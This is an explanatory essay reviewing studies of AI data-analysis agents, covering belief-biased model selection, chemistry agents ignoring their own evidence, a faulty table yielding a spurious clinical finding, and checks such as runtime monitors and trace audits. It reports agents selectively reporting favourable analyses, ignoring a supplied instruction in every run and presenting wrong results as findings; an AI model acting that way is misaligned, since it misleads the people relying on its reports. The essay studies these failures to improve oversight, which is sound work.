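Telling an agent that it holds a belief can bias its results, even if no one asks for a particular result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents told they were for or against immigration began with nearly the same estimates of its effect on support for the welfare state. Their estimates diverged as they decided what to try next, and further when they chose which model to report. The two groups reached opposing conclusions even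 after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship. A reader who sees only the chosen model therefore faces a selection effect.

### Chemistry agents and their own experiments

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that agents disregarded the results of their own chemistry experiments. It is based on the study by Ríos-García and colleagues that found unused results in 68% of records. In one task, an agent had to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, testing flame colours and measuring acidity, with a limited amount of liquid.

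Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models tested, labelled each step in 619 records as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment, an update or a commitment, and linked related steps. On a sample of 25 records, its labels agreed with human ones about 96% of the time. In 53% of all records, the agent made a claim it never tested. The agent used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7% of records.

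The agents revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26% of records. Science News presents this as how often agents successfully used contrary evidence, but the percentage is of all records, including any in which the first hypothesis was right and nothing contradicted it. To measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence, one would need to count only the records that contain it.

The best agents had near-perfect success rates on well-specified workflows such as guided molecular simulations, but none reached 60% on the broadest version of the ion task. Seeing the first steps of a successful attempt helped agents with the workflows, but in the ion task they benefited only when they saw nearly the whole solution.

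Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the model can't repair these failures. In their analysis, the choice of software framework accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. But they compared only two frameworks, which differed mainly in how the agent expressed its actions. Neither checked the agent's work, so the comparison provides little evidence about frameworks that do.

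### From a faulty table to a published finding

None of the studies cited here traces a published error to an agent, but an agent came close to causing one in a run on the eye data. It had to divide each eye's follow-up into intervals so that the regression could use values that change over time. It wrote this step in Python, although the original analysis used R. The program reported no error but produced 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the original.

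The faulty table made the model look better than the original. Its concordance, a measure of how often a model correctly predicts which of two eyes will reach an outcome first, was 0.867 instead of 0.749. For the second outcome, the effect was reversed, and the agent reported as a finding that better initial vision was "paradoxically" associated with keeping good vision for a shorter time.

If a clinic with no earlier analysis to compare against had submitted this work to a journal, the reviewers would have seen a suitable plan in the methods section, an impressive concordance and a surprising result. If they had not asked for the code, the journal might have published the paper, and doctors might then have warned patients with good vision to expect an early decline.

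The clinic could have found the fault without a published reference. Dividing follow-up more finely doesn't by itself change the estimates from this kind of regression, so some of the extra rows were probably wrong as well as unnecessary. Checking that each eye's intervals don't overlap and that each eye reaches the outcome at most once might have exposed the wrong rows.

### Remedies and their evidence

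**Statements of how the data arose.** A team could supply knowledge that the table lacks by requiring a written account of who entered the data, how doctors chose treatments and why values are missing. No study cited here tests this requirement directly. The closest evidence is that models predicted deaths better when researchers explained what missing blood tests meant. Someone would still have to check that the agent used the account. In the eye study, explicit selection rules in the supplied plan largely fixed the choice of eyes, but the agent ignored the instruction about injections in every completed run.

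Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BIASINSPECTOR*, had one agent measure imbalances and associations in data and added a second to review and advise it. With GPT-4o, a model long since replaced, the second agent raised the overall score only from 76.5 to 77.5. The score for associations between variables rose from 64.8 to 72.7, but the score for distributions of single variables fell slightly.

An AI reviewer's judgment also depends on what it sees and what it is asked to assess. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, an AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reported analyses. For each one, it saw a detailed summary but not the 99 analyses that the agent had rejected, so it could not detect selective reporting. Zhang and Li gave AI judges the benchmark's original answers along with runs on the reversed gene data. The judges usually gave higher marks to runs that ignored the data. A run that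 followed the data had about a 12% chance of outscoring one that ignored it, but this rose to more than 70% when Zhang and Li asked the judges to assess whether the answer followed from the data.

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that checks an agent's operations as it works. It is unrelated to the RADAR benchmark of damaged tables. In one task, an ordinary agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It combined them without specifying which rows belonged together and got 25 rows instead of five. RADAR stopped this operation and required a rule for pairing the rows. It also rejects a search for "United States" if a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada".

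On 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors (wrong answers that looked normal), while DS-STAR, the strongest earlier agent on two of the three benchmarks, made 405. With its checks, feedback and repairs switched off, RADAR made 377. Among the answers delivered, errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but errors in choosing the data or their scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%.

When a join silently dropped a year of data, the agent found the gap because it had inspected the table and RADAR had kept the output. The system does not halt whenever rows disappear. Doing so would raise many false alarms, since filters are supposed to remove rows. For the same reason, a simple count would not have shown that the 184 missing eyes were a mistake.

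An agent can get the right answer from a faulty computation. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) put 100 database questions to Claude Haiku 4.5 in three ways and audited its queries by comparing their operations with those in a reference query. Of its 66 correct answers, 35 failed the audit, for example because of a missing filter or a wrong join. The true share of faulty computations may be lower, because a valid query can fail the audit if it is written differently. Dutta and Moharir point out that passing the audit does not show that the data are complete or suitable for a decision.

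Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics assessed 40 of the analyses in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, with three reviewers per analysis. For 78% of the analyses, a majority of the three reviewers gave a pass, although agreement between individual reviewers was low. Like the AI reviewer, they saw only the chosen analysis. Unlike most reviewers, the researchers who found the errors in the eye study had the code and a known correct answer, and they could compare the code with the plan line by line.

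The remedies differ in which flaws they could reveal:

| Flaw | What could reveal it | Knowledge needed from outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| A join that drops a year | a runtime check or an audit | which years the question covers |
| A variable included against the plan | an audit that compares the code with the plan | the plan |
| Adjustment for a consequence of treatment | a statement of the order of events, or an expert reviewer | what happened first and what affects what |
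| An unrecorded confounder | a statement from the people who chose the treatments | how they chose |
| Values missing not at random | a statement from the people who collected the data, or follow-up of the missing cases | why the values are missing |
| A proxy outcome | the user, or a reviewer who knows the purpose | what the decision is meant to achieve |
| One favourable analysis chosen from many | a complete log, or many independent analyses | none, if the log is complete |

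### Comparison with human analysts

Human analyses have many of the same faults. The published eye study used a regression that assumes each variable's effect on the hazard stays constant over time, but several key variables violated this assumption. The original code also didn't account for correlation between observations from the same patient. The agent did no better in the original runs, where it never tested the assumption. When the London team later asked it to run diagnostic checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs. A journal or hospital could easily make such a request routine.

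The best system came close to human experts on KramaBench, a set of 104 practical questions in six fields that require an analyst to find and combine files. Yan and colleagues' system scored 0.738 with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 0.768 for the experts and 0.610 for the next-best agent using that model. The experts did much better than the system on biomedical questions (1.00 against 0.67) but worse on wildfire questions (0.66 against 0.76).

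Agents also disagree with one another, as human teams do. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported a hypothesis, even though the researchers had specified the quantity to estimate. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude agents studied the same stock market records. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both measures are legitimate, so a report should state which one it uses and preferably give both.

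*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that agents' estimates generally stayed near the range of human teams' estimates. The exception was one combined measure of social policy attitudes, which the agents probably built from a more uniform set of questions. In the immigration study, the gap in estimates between agents with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views, but the corresponding gap in the strength of the statistical evidence was nearly nine times as large among the agents as among the human teams. A biased agent may therefore produce an estimate of ordinary size that appears far more certain than it should.

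The best argument for agents is that they can cheaply check how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. Each analysis in the immigration study took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, and the agent logged every model it tried. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* uses such logs to calculate an m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. The human teams' analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of plausible results 13.5% of the time, which suggests that some teams had made unusual analytical choices. Human teams could also run hundreds of alternative analyses, but the labour usually makes this impractical.

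However, an unusual analysis can still be sound, and agents may all overlook the same good one. In the stock market study, all 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the relative changes that 58% of human teams had used. If agents like these supplied the plausible analyses for an m-value, a sound human result could look extreme because no agent had used its method. Including models from several companies and some human analysts would reduce this risk.

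These comparisons measure scores and estimates, not whether agents or people detect flaws. To find out whether agents notice confounding or missing data more often than people do, researchers would have to give both the same mix of flawed and sound datasets, the same neutral request and the same amount of time to ask questions.
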